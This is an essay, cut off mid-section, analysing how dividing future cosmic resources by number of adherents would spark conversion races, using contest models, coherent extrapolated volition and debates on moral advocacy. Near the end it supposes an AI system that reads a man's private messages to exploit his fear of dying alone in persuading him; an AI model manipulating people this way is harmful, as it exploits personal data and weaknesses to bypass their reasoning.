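# Persuasion and Conversion Races When Future Resources Are Shared by Number of Adherents

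## Dividing future resources by counting who holds each view

Headcount weighting gives each moral or religious view a share of resources equal to the fraction of people who hold it. The rule matters most for the long-term future, because an advanced civilization might control billions of galaxies while its members still disagree about what to do with them. Under this rule, rival groups can each increase their view's share by winning converts, a side effect that few writers have examined.

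Suppose 100 people hold three views between them. Fifty hold view A, thirty hold B and twenty hold C, so A gets 50 percent of the resources, B gets 30 and C gets 20. More generally, let n_i be the number of people who hold view i, N the number of people in the count and R the total stock of resources. Then:

> share of view i = (n_i / N) × R

One more adherent is therefore worth R/N, where an adherent is anyone the count assigns to a view, whether they believe it or only say they do. If one person leaves B for A, A rises to 51 percent and B drops to 29. Under majority rule, a convert changes the outcome only by tipping the vote, whereas under a proportional rule every convert brings in the same amount, however large the view already is.

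If the count covers all living humans, it includes some, such as infants, who hold no view, so the rule needs a provision for their portions. If a trustee sets those portions aside, winning over an uncommitted person gains a view the full R/N without reducing any rival's share. If the portions are instead split among the existing views, N includes only committed people and grows with each newcomer. One newcomer would then move A from 50 of 100 to 51 of 101, a gain of about half a percentage point, or C from 20 of 100 to 21 of 101, a gain of about 0.8 points.

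### What one person's share amounts to

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) worked out how much of the universe humanity could ever influence. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light leaving Earth today will never reach most of the galaxies now visible. The region it can reach, which Ord calls the affectable universe, is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It holds less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can observe, and that fraction is shrinking.

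*A Map of the Universe*, a cosmology paper, estimates that the observable universe contains about 170 billion bright galaxies and that our radio signals will ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Ord's sphere has roughly 4.5 percent of the observable universe's volume, so it should contain between 7 and 8 billion bright galaxies. An equal division among the roughly 8 billion people alive would give each person about one bright galaxy, or 250 billion stars, slightly more than the 200 billion the paper assumes for the Milky Way.

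These are upper limits, because ships travel slower than light and those that leave later can reach less. Ord also warns that the boundaries would move if the standard model of an accelerating universe were wrong. Still, on this estimate, a preacher who converts a village of 500 people moves about 500 galaxies from one use to another.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes preferences by how fast their returns diminish. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life gets almost nothing from a second galaxy, while someone who wants as many happy beings or as many shrines as possible may value the billionth galaxy as much as the first. R/N measures the resources a convert brings to a view, but it measures the convert's value by that view's standards only if the view is of the second kind.

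### Why anyone would divide by heads

Part of the appeal of headcount weighting is that it is fair to people. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that the programmers of a powerful AI "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else," and headcount weighting applies the same idea to resources. It isn't fair to views, though, because a true view that nobody holds gets nothing, while a foolish view held by one billion of the world's eight billion people gets an eighth of the resources.

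Dividing resources may also be safer than competing for all of them. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik imagined deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, racing for control of the future against animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in those ecosystems. If each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, its expected value is 50. But the ecologists care most about diversity and large animals, so the two sides could agree to eliminate most of the suffering animals while keeping what the ecologists value most, and each might then get 60 for certain. Tomasik noted an exception for agents who value resources by the square of the amount. To them, half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter of the whole, so an even chance of getting everything is worth more than a guaranteed half. He thought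 such agents were rare.

Secure shares also give people something to trade with. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and both think the world is better for it. Neither would accept a deal that left things worse, by their own standards, than no deal, so the starting point matters a lot. Headcount weighting would set that starting point by giving each view a proportional share, which it would keep if talks failed.

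From that starting point, the gains could be very large. Forethought describes a settlement in which people with ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into their utopia while total utilitarians, who want to maximize the sum of wellbeing, take all the other accessible galaxies, so each group gets nearly everything it wanted. The essay also lists obstacles to such a settlement, including concentrated power and majority votes that ban what a minority values. A proportional division avoids both at the outset. A view held by one person in a million would have about 8,000 adherents and, on the figures above, receive nearly as many galaxies.

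Trade works less well between people who want the same things for incompatible purposes. In Forethought's example, two people who agree that worship is important but disagree about which deity to worship have little to offer each other, and each might strike a better bargain with an environmentalist. Followers of similar religions, who have little to gain by trading, would therefore seem to have comparatively more to gain by converting one another.

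Treating shares as a starting point for bargaining also creates a serious problem. In a 2023 note on *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with spotting it. The note concerns a scheme in which a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if bargaining fails, so a group's chance of ruling equals its fraction of the participants. Suppose 1 percent sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The other 99 percent would then concede the whole future to avoid the gamble. The sum is the same if galaxies are divided instead of chances, since 1 percent of the resources at −100 outweighs 99 percent at +1. A headcount rule would need a limit on what people may do with their shares.

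### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal that begins with everyone alive is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from Yudkowsky's essay of the same name. A superintelligent AI would do what existing people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, wherever their wishes would then agree. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, and the AI is supposed to act on volitions.

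CEV includes every living person on equal terms but, unlike headcount weighting, reserves no share of the result for anyone. A muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity could lose to a clear and strong preference of 10 percent. Yudkowsky also conceded that a bloc of 80 percent might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, and he declined to rule this out in advance because he didn't trust himself to write the exceptions correctly. Under headcount weighting, the twenty people who hold C in the 100-person case would keep their 20 percent whatever the other eighty wanted.

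Arbital's reasons for starting from everyone alive, rather than from all mammals or everyone who has ever existed, are mostly about simplicity and politics. "Everyone alive" is meant as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiation because it stands out. The dead can't object to being excluded, and the living can include them later if that turns out to be right. The same goes for animals, with the further worry that counting them from the start could lock in a mistake. Young children and uncontacted tribes also have no power to object, but they are counted because they will live in the resulting future and because leaving them out would complicate the boundary.

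Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting instructions. His argument asks what advice each party would give a stranger who was about to build such a system, if the stranger would strike the adviser's own name from any answer. A man who thinks he should own the world can't get anyone else to recommend that. Yudkowsky then considered a harder case, a team of al-Qaeda programmers. They would like an atheist programmer to consult only Islam, but they know he would refuse. The best they can ask of him is to extrapolate all of humanity, and he would ask the same of them. Each side can still expect better-informed people to adopt its view. Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know whether careful projects might still find something to fight about.

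The same design would also weaken the motive to recruit, although Yudkowsky's essay is about fighting rather than conversion. Under CEV, a convert who would drop the new view on learning the facts adds nothing to it. This protection depends on the assumption that people reach the same views wherever they start. Forethought doubts this, arguing that people who start from different moral outlooks and reflect in different ways could move further apart even without making any factual errors. If so, changing someone's starting point would still affect the outcome, and recruiters would still gain something by converting people today.

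### Heads, wealth and power

A commenter on the Arbital article disputed that equal weight per living person is the natural place to settle. The commenter imagined five people who each prefer a different rule. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive. Bob would include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis wants to count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for future generations. The commenter thought none of these rules was a strong Schelling point.

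According to the comment, the peace argument counts against equal weights. The obvious way to avoid conflict is to give each person enough influence that nobody gains by defecting, but equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. Growth only partly solves this problem. More resources can satisfy people who want pleasant lives for themselves, but people who care about what happens across the universe still compete for the same resources.

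Tomasik used bargaining theory to reach a similar conclusion. He argued that each side's share of a compromise depends on its probability of winning if the fight went on, which in turn depends on money, political and cultural influence, technology and growth prospects. Those with more power get more of what they want, even though people may feel that everyone deserves an equal say. In the 100-person case, suppose that the twenty people who hold C control half of the wealth and weapons. They would have an even chance of winning everything in a fight, but would get only 20 percent under headcount weighting. They would have reason to accept the count only if fighting were ruinous, or if someone strong enough to compel them enforced it.

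This is a good objection to headcount weighting as a forecast. It is weaker against the rule as a proposal, since constitutions do sometimes hold powerful minorities to equal votes. But it means someone would have to enforce the rule.

Wealth is the alternative to headcount that currently gets the most attention. The AI Futures Project offers its long scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to a critical LessWrong post from July 2026, *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the scenario's epilogue has the distribution of wealth before advanced AI carry over into permanent property rights over cosmic resources, with some people buying up others' galaxies. Another sceptical post, *on owning galaxies*, casts doubt on whether property rights would survive the arrival of such AI, a doubt that applies equally to shares allocated by headcount.

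### Whose probabilities, whose shares, whose word

Credence weighting can be mistaken for counting adherents, but it is a different rule. It gives each view a share equal to the probability that one decision-maker assigns to its being right. If the decision-maker thinks A has a 10 percent chance of being correct, B 30 percent and C 60 percent, then C gets 60 percent of the resources, although only twenty of the hundred people believe it. Under this rule, all persuasion would be aimed at the decision-maker, and recruiting more adherents would achieve nothing unless the decision-maker treats their number as evidence.

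A mixed rule could also have each person divide one share, R/N, among views in proportion to how probable they find each view. Raising someone's confidence in A from 50 to 60 percent would then give A another tenth of R/N. If everyone is certain of their view, the mixed rule gives the same result as headcount weighting.

The formula also doesn't specify who owns a share after the count. A person-held share belongs to the individual, who can redirect it after a change of mind. If Maya is counted under B and later comes to believe A, her galaxy goes to A's purposes. A view-held share belongs to the view, presumably through some body of trustees. If Maya's share went to B at the count, it stays with B after she leaves, and would stay there even if all thirty adherents left. With person-held shares, the incentive to convert people lasts as long as anyone can still switch, while view-held shares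 concentrate it in the period before the count. This difference matters for proposals to fix the shares early.

A count could measure declared adherence, which is what people say or sign, or sincere adherence, which is what they believe. Suppose Daniel believes B but registers under C because C's organizers pay him. C would get his share, R/N, under a count of declarations, while B would get it under a count of sincere beliefs, if anyone could carry one out. If the share is view-held, C keeps Daniel's galaxy for good, but if it is person-held, he can take the payment, wait for the count and then direct the galaxy to B, unless the organizers can hold him to his word.

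## Why proportional shares create a race for converts

Dividing resources by headcount produces a race for converts if four conditions hold: each view's share depends on how many adherents it has, effort can change that number, adherents want more resources for their view, and no one can stop the others from recruiting. The rule itself ensures the first condition, at least until the count closes or people lose the power to redirect their shares. The other three depend on how people behave, and any of them could fail.

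Churches already act as if effort wins adherents. The Southern Baptist Convention and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints spend tens of millions of dollars a year on spreading their versions of Christianity, according to a Religion News Service report excerpted in Religion & Politics, and their missionaries sometimes work the same areas. These figures don't show whether the spending works. But people evidently recruit even without a share of galaxies at stake, so headcount weighting would strengthen an existing motive.

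Some adherents, such as those who only want to live by their own customs, may be content with the shares they have. Others may want more but leave the recruiting to someone else, since each convert also helps the cause of adherents who did nothing. Luis Corchón's *The theory of contests*, a survey of models in which rivals spend resources to win a prize, considers whether such free-riding puts large groups at a disadvantage. If all members value the prize equally and find each hour of effort harder than the last, members of the larger group each do less, but the group does more in total. But the larger group can do less in total if the winners have to divide the prize. People who want galaxies turned into shrines, no matter who builds them, don't have to divide that prize, so free-riding alone shouldn't make a big religion recruit less than a small one.

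The weakest of the four conditions is that no one can stop the recruiting. Dividing resources by headcount already requires someone strong enough to enforce the count, and that enforcer might restrict recruiting too. Rival groups might also agree to limit it. Without an enforced limit or an agreement, each group has to decide how much to spend on recruiting while its rivals make the same decision.

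### How much rivals would spend

The usual model for such decisions is a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock analysed in 1980. Economists apply it to lobbying, lawsuits and war. Using it for shares of the future extends that work and is not a published result.

Call the organized adherents of a view a faction. Let V be the total value of the shares that belong to people who could still be persuaded, in the same units as the cost of persuading them. Each faction chooses an amount to spend, x, and wins a fraction of the persuadable people equal to its fraction of all the spending. Tullock's formula originally gave the chance of winning an indivisible prize, but Corchón notes that it can also stand for a share of the prize. With two factions:

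> payoff of faction 1 = V × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

Faction 1 should keep spending until one more unit brings in only one unit, which happens when V × x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1. If the factions are alike, both spend the same amount x, so the condition becomes V / (4x) = 1 and each spends V/4. Suppose 40 undecided people each carry a share worth 1, so V = 40. Each faction spends 10 and wins 20 people, for a net gain of 10. If both had spent nothing and the undecided had split evenly, each would have gained 20. But if only one had spent nothing, the other could have won all 40 people by spending almost nothing.

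Total waste grows with the number of rivals. When k equal factions compete for resources worth V, each spends V(k − 1)/k², and together they spend V(k − 1)/k. Ten factions spend 0.9V in total, so each wins a tenth of V but has only a hundredth of V left after subtracting what it spent.

The number of loyal adherents doesn't appear in these formulas. A faction with 50 of them and a faction with 20 get the same return on the next unit of spending, so the larger faction has just as much reason to keep spending. How much factions spend does depend on how strongly people respond to persuasion. If the split depends on the square root of each side's spending, so that quadrupling the effort only doubles its effect, two factions spend V/8 each. If people don't respond at all, nobody spends anything.

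The model may understate how much effort people would put in. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, cite an experiment in which people competing for shares of a prize put in about 30 percent more effort than the model predicts. Overconfidence is one possible reason, and missionaries may be prone to it. Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, found that contestants who overestimate the effect of their own effort can together spend more than the prize is worth. Overconfidence always draws in more contestants, but when it is already very high relative to the number of contestants, a further increase makes each of them spend less.

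### Cheap persuasion and small views

Suppose one of two factions can persuade people at half the other's cost. By Corchón's formula for unequal contestants, it wins two thirds of the persuadable people, and each side spends 2V/9. After this spending, the efficient faction keeps 4V/9 and its rival keeps V/9, compared with V/4 each when their costs are equal.

The same advantage matters more when many factions compete. If one faction in ten needs half the resources the others need for the same recruiting effort, the formula gives it 53 percent of the persuadable people. If two of the ten have this advantage, the other eight drop out, because the two leaders recruit so heavily that an outsider's first unit of effort would only break even.

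If everyone's costs halve, however, spending stays the same. Two equal factions still spend V/4 each, and each buys twice as much persuasion. In this model, AI systems that halve the cost of persuasion for all sides would double the number of appeals each undecided person receives without saving anyone money.

Scruples raise the cost of winning converts, just as better technology lowers it. If a faction refuses to deceive or frighten people and therefore spends twice as much per convert as its rival, it gets a third of the persuadable people instead of half. The race therefore rewards willingness to use whatever works, unless honest methods are the cheapest.

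Views that start with little sympathy also do badly. Corchón describes a version of the contest in which the audience already has leanings. With two factions, recruiting doesn't change the split. If the undecided would divide 75 to 25 without any recruiting, they still do after each side has spent 3V/16. With three factions, the smallest loses ground. In Corchón's example, leanings of 37.5, 37.5 and 25 percent turn into shares of 43, 43 and 14 percent. If the leanings are 40, 40 and 20 percent, then by the same formula, the smallest faction gives up and the two larger ones divide everyone between them, including the 20 percent who would have chosen the smallest faction's view without any recruiting.

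Some of this severity comes from the assumption that only the ratio of spending matters, so a faction that spends nothing wins nobody, however little its rivals spend. Other models use the difference in spending, which lets an inactive faction keep part of the audience. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016) found in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* that rivals in such contests use up only part of the prize. Factions would still have an incentive to recruit without Tullock's exact formula, but figures such as V/4 would change.

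### When the prize dwarfs present wealth

No faction today could spend V/4. If each share is roughly a galaxy, two factions competing for a million undecided people would each have to spend the equivalent of 250,000 galaxies, but everything people now own is on or near Earth.

Suppose two factions compete for a prize V and each has a budget B. If both spend everything, one more unit of spending would return V/(4B), which is greater than 1 as long as B is less than V/4. Both would therefore spend their whole budgets. The fraction of the prize they waste, 2B/V, is close to zero when B is much smaller than V.

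This is awkward for a rule meant to treat people equally. When every faction spends its whole budget, the persuadable people divide in proportion to the budgets, so a faction with three times its rival's money wins three quarters of them. Among people open to persuasion, weighting by headcount would become weighting by wealth. If factions could borrow against galaxies they hadn't yet won, their budgets would grow with the prize, and the race could use up a large part of future resources as well as present ones.

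Most people wouldn't spend all their savings for the sake of distant galaxies, because they also care about their families and homes. The conclusion applies to people committed to a view and to organizations whose whole purpose is to spread one.

Even if the spending is negligible beside V, the race could still misdirect much of V. If it moves a tenth of the undecided to a view they would have rejected after careful thought, then by their own considered standards V/10 goes to the wrong purpose. That is far more than the factions spent. Recruiting also causes conflict. McGinnis, who modelled proselytizing by faith-based organizations as a game, noted that aggressive forms of it, especially by evangelical Christians, had led to political disputes in Russia, China, India, Indonesia and across the Islamic world.

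### Why resource-hungry views race harder

In the model so far, every faction values the millionth galaxy as much as the first. Dickson and colleagues worked out what happens when each additional unit is worth less than the one before. As the prize grows, the fraction of its value that contestants spend to win it shrinks towards zero. They offer this as an explanation for the old puzzle of why companies spend so little on lobbying for such valuable favours.

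Two factions compete for a prize of 200 units. If both value resources in proportion to the amount, each spends 50. If both value them by the square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good, each spends 2.5. Dickson and colleagues assume identical contestants, so they leave out the case with one faction of each kind. Solving their equations for that case gives spending of about 18 for the proportional faction and about 2 for the square-root faction, so the proportional faction takes 180 of the 200 units.

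A conversion race would therefore shift the population towards people who always want more resources, such as total utilitarians or those who want as many shrines as possible, and away from people who would be satisfied with a good life in one corner of the Milky Way. Whether a view is true has no direct effect on how much its adherents want resources.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts a similar outcome from trade. People whose preferences can be satisfied with few resources would accept a safe holding near Earth and give up claims to remote regions, which might already be occupied. They could end up with a small part of the universe, but they would have exchanged something they hardly value for something they want. In a conversion race, their movement loses members and, with them, claims to nearby galaxies. A view could vanish this way even though satisfying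 its adherents would have taken almost no resources from everyone else.

### Competing by changing the doctrine

Tullock's model treats each view as fixed, while models of religious competition let views change. In McBride (2005), denominations choose how strict to be, and each person then joins the one closest to their preferred strictness. A church that wants more members can relax or tighten its rules, depending on how strict its rivals are and how much strictness people without a church want. Under headcount weighting, a faction could similarly win a larger share by giving up some of the goals it wanted the share for.

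These models differ on where the denominations end up. In a later review, McBride (2019) found that the results vary with the number of groups, their order of entry, what the groups want, and whether people may stay unaffiliated. The models are therefore better evidence that doctrines would move than of which direction they would take.

Economists have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether competition for converts is healthy. David Hume thought that clergy have an incentive to distort their religion's message, so a monopoly might serve people better, while Adam Smith thought competition might improve on monopoly. The model in Eswaran (2009), *Competition and Performance in the Marketplace for Religion*, can produce either result. Dividing resources by headcount would strengthen the incentive Hume worried about, because a distorted message that attracts more people would also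 bring the religion more galaxies.

A race can also end when one side withdraws. *Competition between Judaism and Christianity* (2014) models an established religion that can threaten to expand if a rival enters its market. If entry takes enough resources, the threat works and the incumbent keeps its monopoly, though it puts in more effort than it would with no potential rival. The paper uses the model to explain why Jews stopped seeking converts in the first century, when they faced Christian competition. Under headcount weighting, a view without active rivals may likewise recruit hard to keep potential ones out.

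### Majority rule and credence weighting

The incentives are different if resources aren't shared in proportion to the number of adherents. Suppose 60 people hold view X, 40 hold view Y, and a decision-maker thinks Y has a 30 percent chance of being right. Y's adherents then start converting people from X.

| Converts Y has won | Y's share under headcount weighting | Y's share if the majority takes all | Y's share under credence weighting |
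|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 45% | 0% | 30% |
| 11 | 51% | 100% | 30% |
| 20 | 60% | 100% | 30% |

If the majority takes all, only the eleventh convert changes Y's share, and later ones just protect Y's majority. A close contest would be fiercer than under headcount weighting, but a hopeless one might not take place at all, whereas headcount weighting gives both sides a reason to seek converts however lopsided the contest is.

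Research on elections supports this contrast. Snyder (1989), in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, compared parties that want as many legislative seats as possible with parties that want the best chance of a majority, and found that the two goals can lead them to behave differently. *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections* calculated that US presidential candidates should concentrate on states that are both closely divided and likely to decide the national result, and real campaigns came close to doing this. Under headcount weighting, recruiters would instead go wherever converts took the fewest resources to win.

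Majority rule also creates a motive to keep a population divided. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies, can pay to shift public opinion, and doesn't know which policies it will favour later. Whenever it intervenes, the elite pushes society towards an even split, and it does so faster as AI makes persuasion cheaper. This is probably because creating a majority for either side costs little when the public is evenly divided. Proportional shares remove this motive, since moving from 49 to 51 percent is worth no more than moving from 9 to 11.

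Under credence weighting, converts no longer matter, but rivals still compete. *Contested Persuasion*, by Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes two rivals who produce evidence for a decision-maker with prior beliefs and possible biases. The decision-maker uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Each side's chance of success depends on its resources and organization, the decision-maker's biases and the truth. Tullock-style formulas can be derived from this process, which gives the contest model a better foundation than analogy with war or bribery.

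The prize can be just as large under credence weighting. If argument could move the decision-maker's probabilities by ten percentage points, groups would compete for a tenth of all resources, just as they would if a tenth of humanity were open to persuasion. Tullock's model predicts the same spending in both cases, but under credence weighting all of it would target one person instead of 800 million. Unlike most of the 800 million, that person could have a large staff to check the evidence and could insist on hearing every side. However, a single successful bribe or threat could redirect the whole tenth.

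### What is lost when one view absorbs the rest

Headcount weighting initially gives billions of people a say. A race for converts makes these owners more alike, even though their number stays the same, and some of the benefits of broad ownership depend on their differences.

One such benefit is the chance to fund what *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls moral public goods, things that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values filling a galaxy with simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as filling it with something everyone cares about a little, such as civilizations of happy people. Acting alone, they all choose copies. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. People with identical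 values would need no such deal, so if everyone converted to one view, they would lose nothing by that view's standards, but they would lose what they would have valued had they not converted.

A race that stops halfway could do more damage to such deals. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes ten people from ten nations. Each values a unit of resources at 1 if it funds copies of themselves, 0.8 if it funds their own nation's glory, and 0.11 if it funds hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If all ten fund hedonium, each gets a value of 1.1, more than the 1 they could get alone. But if recruiters gather the same ten people into two nations of five, each nation can produce five units of its own glory, worth 4 to every member, and no one prefers the universal deal anymore. Larger blocs make it easier to cooperate within a group, which leaves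 less reason to cooperate across groups.

Diversity may also improve people's thinking. Forethought argues that a lone ruler would probably hear only from flatterers, while powerful people who disagree with one another would have to face criticism. Most of this gain comes from having tens or hundreds of powerful people instead of one. A larger group is more likely to include someone who will champion a rare moral idea that the others would accept if they understood it. In a conversion race, that idea could disappear before anyone had developed it, because its few supporters lacked the resources to recruit.

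The same essay uses the term "bodhisattvas" for rare people who are strongly motivated to pursue the correct values. It supposes that most other people care only about nearby galaxies, so bodhisattvas split the distant ones with rivals who want them for incompatible purposes. If the two groups are equally common, bodhisattvas can expect half of the distant galaxies. That estimate assumes the size of each group is fixed, but in a conversion race, rivals who manipulate people could outnumber bodhisattvas who refuse to.

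Diversity also has costs, because a more diverse group is more likely to include someone who would destroy a great deal if they could. Weighing these risks against the benefits, a Forethought essay estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, assuming they differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen people do today. The estimate depends heavily on guesses about how common good and bad actors are, and the essay suggests the true figure is probably higher.

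Eight billion owners would be far above that range, so humanity could lose many views before running short of diversity by this measure. Members of the same religion also disagree about much. The danger is greatest if recruiters can make converts think alike on everything that affects how they would use a galaxy, or if a few factions that need far fewer resources to win each convert drive out the rest.

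## When persuasion informs people and when it only moves shares

When Maya leaves view B for view A, her conversion moves a share of resources worth R/N from B to A without changing the total. It could still benefit people on both sides if she changed her mind because she learned something. If a recruiter frightened or tricked her, nobody learned anything, and the effort of converting her produced only the transfer.

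Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, have argued about this under the name "moral advocacy". The entry *Moral advocacy* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the movement, defines the term as promoting moral values one considers beneficial.

### The dispute over spreading values

Tomasik argued for moral advocacy in April 2013, and one version of his argument assumes that resources are divided in proportion to each view's number of supporters. Suppose U of the N people trying to shape the future want to fill it with hedonium, and humanity settles space with probability P. Hedonium gets U/N of the resources if humanity settles space, so its supporters can expect a fraction P × U/N of the future they want.

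They can increase this product by making survival more likely or by recruiting. If one project would raise P by X percent and another would raise U by Y percent, they should choose the project with the larger percentage. Tomasik guessed that a multi-million-dollar organization would be lucky to raise the chance of survival by 0.1 percent, but could plausibly increase the number of people who support a rare view by 1, 5 or 10 percent. Recruiting has less of an advantage when the view is more common. If it already had 50 million supporters out of 500 million, the same organization might win 50,000 more, an increase of only 0.1 percent.

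When future resources are shared by number of adherents, each convert adds the same share to a view with 5,000 adherents as to one with 50 million. But the larger view would lose far more from extinction, so its adherents have more reason to protect humanity. By this reasoning, adherents of the smallest views have the strongest reason to recruit instead of helping to prevent extinction.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took the opposite position two months later in *Against moral advocacy* (2013). He thought it far-fetched that anyone could steer society's long-term values, but he mainly argued that doing so wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it worked. Tobias Baumann's 2017 survey of the debate, *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, explains why. If one group spreads its values, other groups will spread opposing ones, and nothing changes on balance. Likewise, in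 the contest model, two equal factions each spend V/4 to reach an even split that they could have had without spending anything.

Tomasik later added a note to his essay saying that he disagreed with it insofar as it encouraged people to pursue their own advantage where everyone would do better by holding back. He credited Christiano's arguments with showing him how valuable compromise could be. He still defended using logical arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, which he thought they should welcome. But he rejected purely self-promotional campaigning because it uses up resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone.

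Baumann, who wants more people to care about suffering, remained mildly optimistic about advocacy. In his view, advocacy partly promotes moral reflection, by giving people arguments on both sides and leading them towards the position they would endorse after thinking it over. It also partly just promotes the advocate's values, and only this effect raises a cooperation problem. He added that even pure promotion is positive-sum unless two value systems are complete opposites, which they almost never are, since nobody, for example, wants to minimize total welfare.

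That claim is too strong for shares of a fixed stock. Suppose the adherents of A and B each value a galaxy at 1 if it serves their own purpose and at 0.3 if it serves the other's. When Maya moves from B to A, A's adherents gain 0.7 and B's lose 0.7. The overlap in their values lowers the stakes, but one side still gains at the other's expense. Both sides gain if Maya had instead planned to fill her galaxy with copies of herself, which neither side values. Her conversion to A is then worth 1 to A's adherents and 0.3 to B's. Baumann's point therefore applies well to people converted from selfishness, one of his own examples, but less well to people converted from a rival cause.

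He also defended what he called the common-sense method, in which every group promotes its own priorities and the groups compromise later, as in a parliament. Under headcount weighting, however, this method would amount to holding a conversion race before the compromise, because each group's share would depend on its success in recruiting.

### Gandhi's pill and Farmer Joe

In his essay on compromise, Tomasik considers an activist who persuades people that the death penalty is wrong. She moves supporters from one camp to another, but if she uses convincing arguments, she also leaves society better informed, which most people should want. How much she informs people depends on her methods. Tomasik lists legitimate ones, such as factual evidence, philosophical logic and clear thought experiments, and underhanded ones, such as deceptive images, ominous music and smears.

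Two lobby groups that fight with underhanded methods would both do better to cancel some of their spending and give the money to a cause they agree on. Toby Ord suggested this in 2008 for charities on opposite sides of gun control and abortion. This reasoning applies less to groups that improve the debate, because people learn from them even when the groups' effects on public opinion cancel out.

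Whether B's remaining adherents benefit from losing an honest argument depends on what they want. Forethought describes a character, Alice, who is motivated at least partly by doing what is best, whatever that turns out to be. If Alice holds B and Maya had good reasons for leaving it, Alice has learned that her own galaxy may be going to the wrong purpose. Someone who wants shrines whether or not there is a god to worship loses a galaxy and gets nothing in return. Forethought argues against expecting people to converge on Alice's attitude, even under reasonably good conditions, so honest persuasion would often still leave a losing side.

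Tomasik gives two examples of people who don't want their values changed at all. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows that he would then kill people and he doesn't want that now. Most of us would agree with him. Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves, doesn't want to change his mind either. Tomasik concedes that persuading Joe, even by purely intellectual arguments, technically harms him. Which methods count as legitimate is "in the eye of the hearer," and Joe considers them all underhanded.

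Tomasik suggests two ways around Joe's refusal. Opponents of slavery have so much more power that any compromise would be more than 99 percent on their side, or they could offer Joe something he wants, such as a couple of extra shirts, for permission to persuade him. Neither works well when resources are divided by headcount. Joe gets R/N however weak his camp is, and with a galaxy of his own he doesn't need extra shirts. He might also take the offer as an insult, since Tomasik notes that offering people money to violate a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise.

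The two examples rule out some simple tests of legitimacy. Requiring the listener's consent in advance protects Gandhi, but it lets Joe veto every argument against slavery. Asking converts afterwards whether they are glad they changed gives the right result for Joe, who would probably be ashamed of his old views, but it would also count the pill as legitimate, because the new Gandhi would be content to kill.

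The listener's own standard can also be too lax. A woman may see nothing wrong with a preacher who hides the evidence against his miracles, because he taught her that doubt is a sin. In a conversion race, factions would have reason to teach their members to trust the faction's methods and distrust everyone else's. If each listener's standard determined which conversions counted, a faction could protect its shares by training its adherents to call every outside argument a trick.

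Another option is the standard listeners would accept after careful reflection. But Baumann observes that what people endorse on reflection often depends on which values they encountered first or on the values of people they respect. A faction that reached someone early could therefore influence the standard as well as the person's beliefs.

It may help to separate the right to refuse a conversation from the question of which conversions count. Joe can close his door to campaigners, just as anyone can refuse a leaflet. If he listens and changes his mind, it seems better to judge the change by a public standard that applies equally to all views than by his earlier hostility. The pill would fail almost any such standard because it gives Gandhi no reason to kill, whereas an argument for racial equality would pass.

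### Three converts and five definitions

A public standard needs a definition of manipulation. Roughly, to manipulate people is to change what they believe or want by means that bypass or exploit weaknesses in their reasoning. Philosophers disagree about how to make this precise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most of their attempts under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Three ways of gaining an adherent show how much the choice matters:

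- An animal welfare group shows Maya genuine footage of caged hens, which it chose because it is upsetting.
- An AI system that has read Daniel's messages knows he is afraid of dying alone. It sends him only the true arguments for joining a close-knit church that are most likely to move him.
- Ruth's parents teach her one religion from birth through stories, songs and daily prayer, and she never seriously considers another.

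Taken literally, bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Hardly anything meets that condition, and guilt trips don't. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defined manipulation more broadly, as influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This definition covers a surgeon who gets patients to agree to an operation by telling them that 90 percent survive rather than that 10 percent die. It excludes nagging and peer pressure, which are hard not to notice. An even broader definition includes every non-rational influence, but then dressing up for a job interview would count as manipulation.

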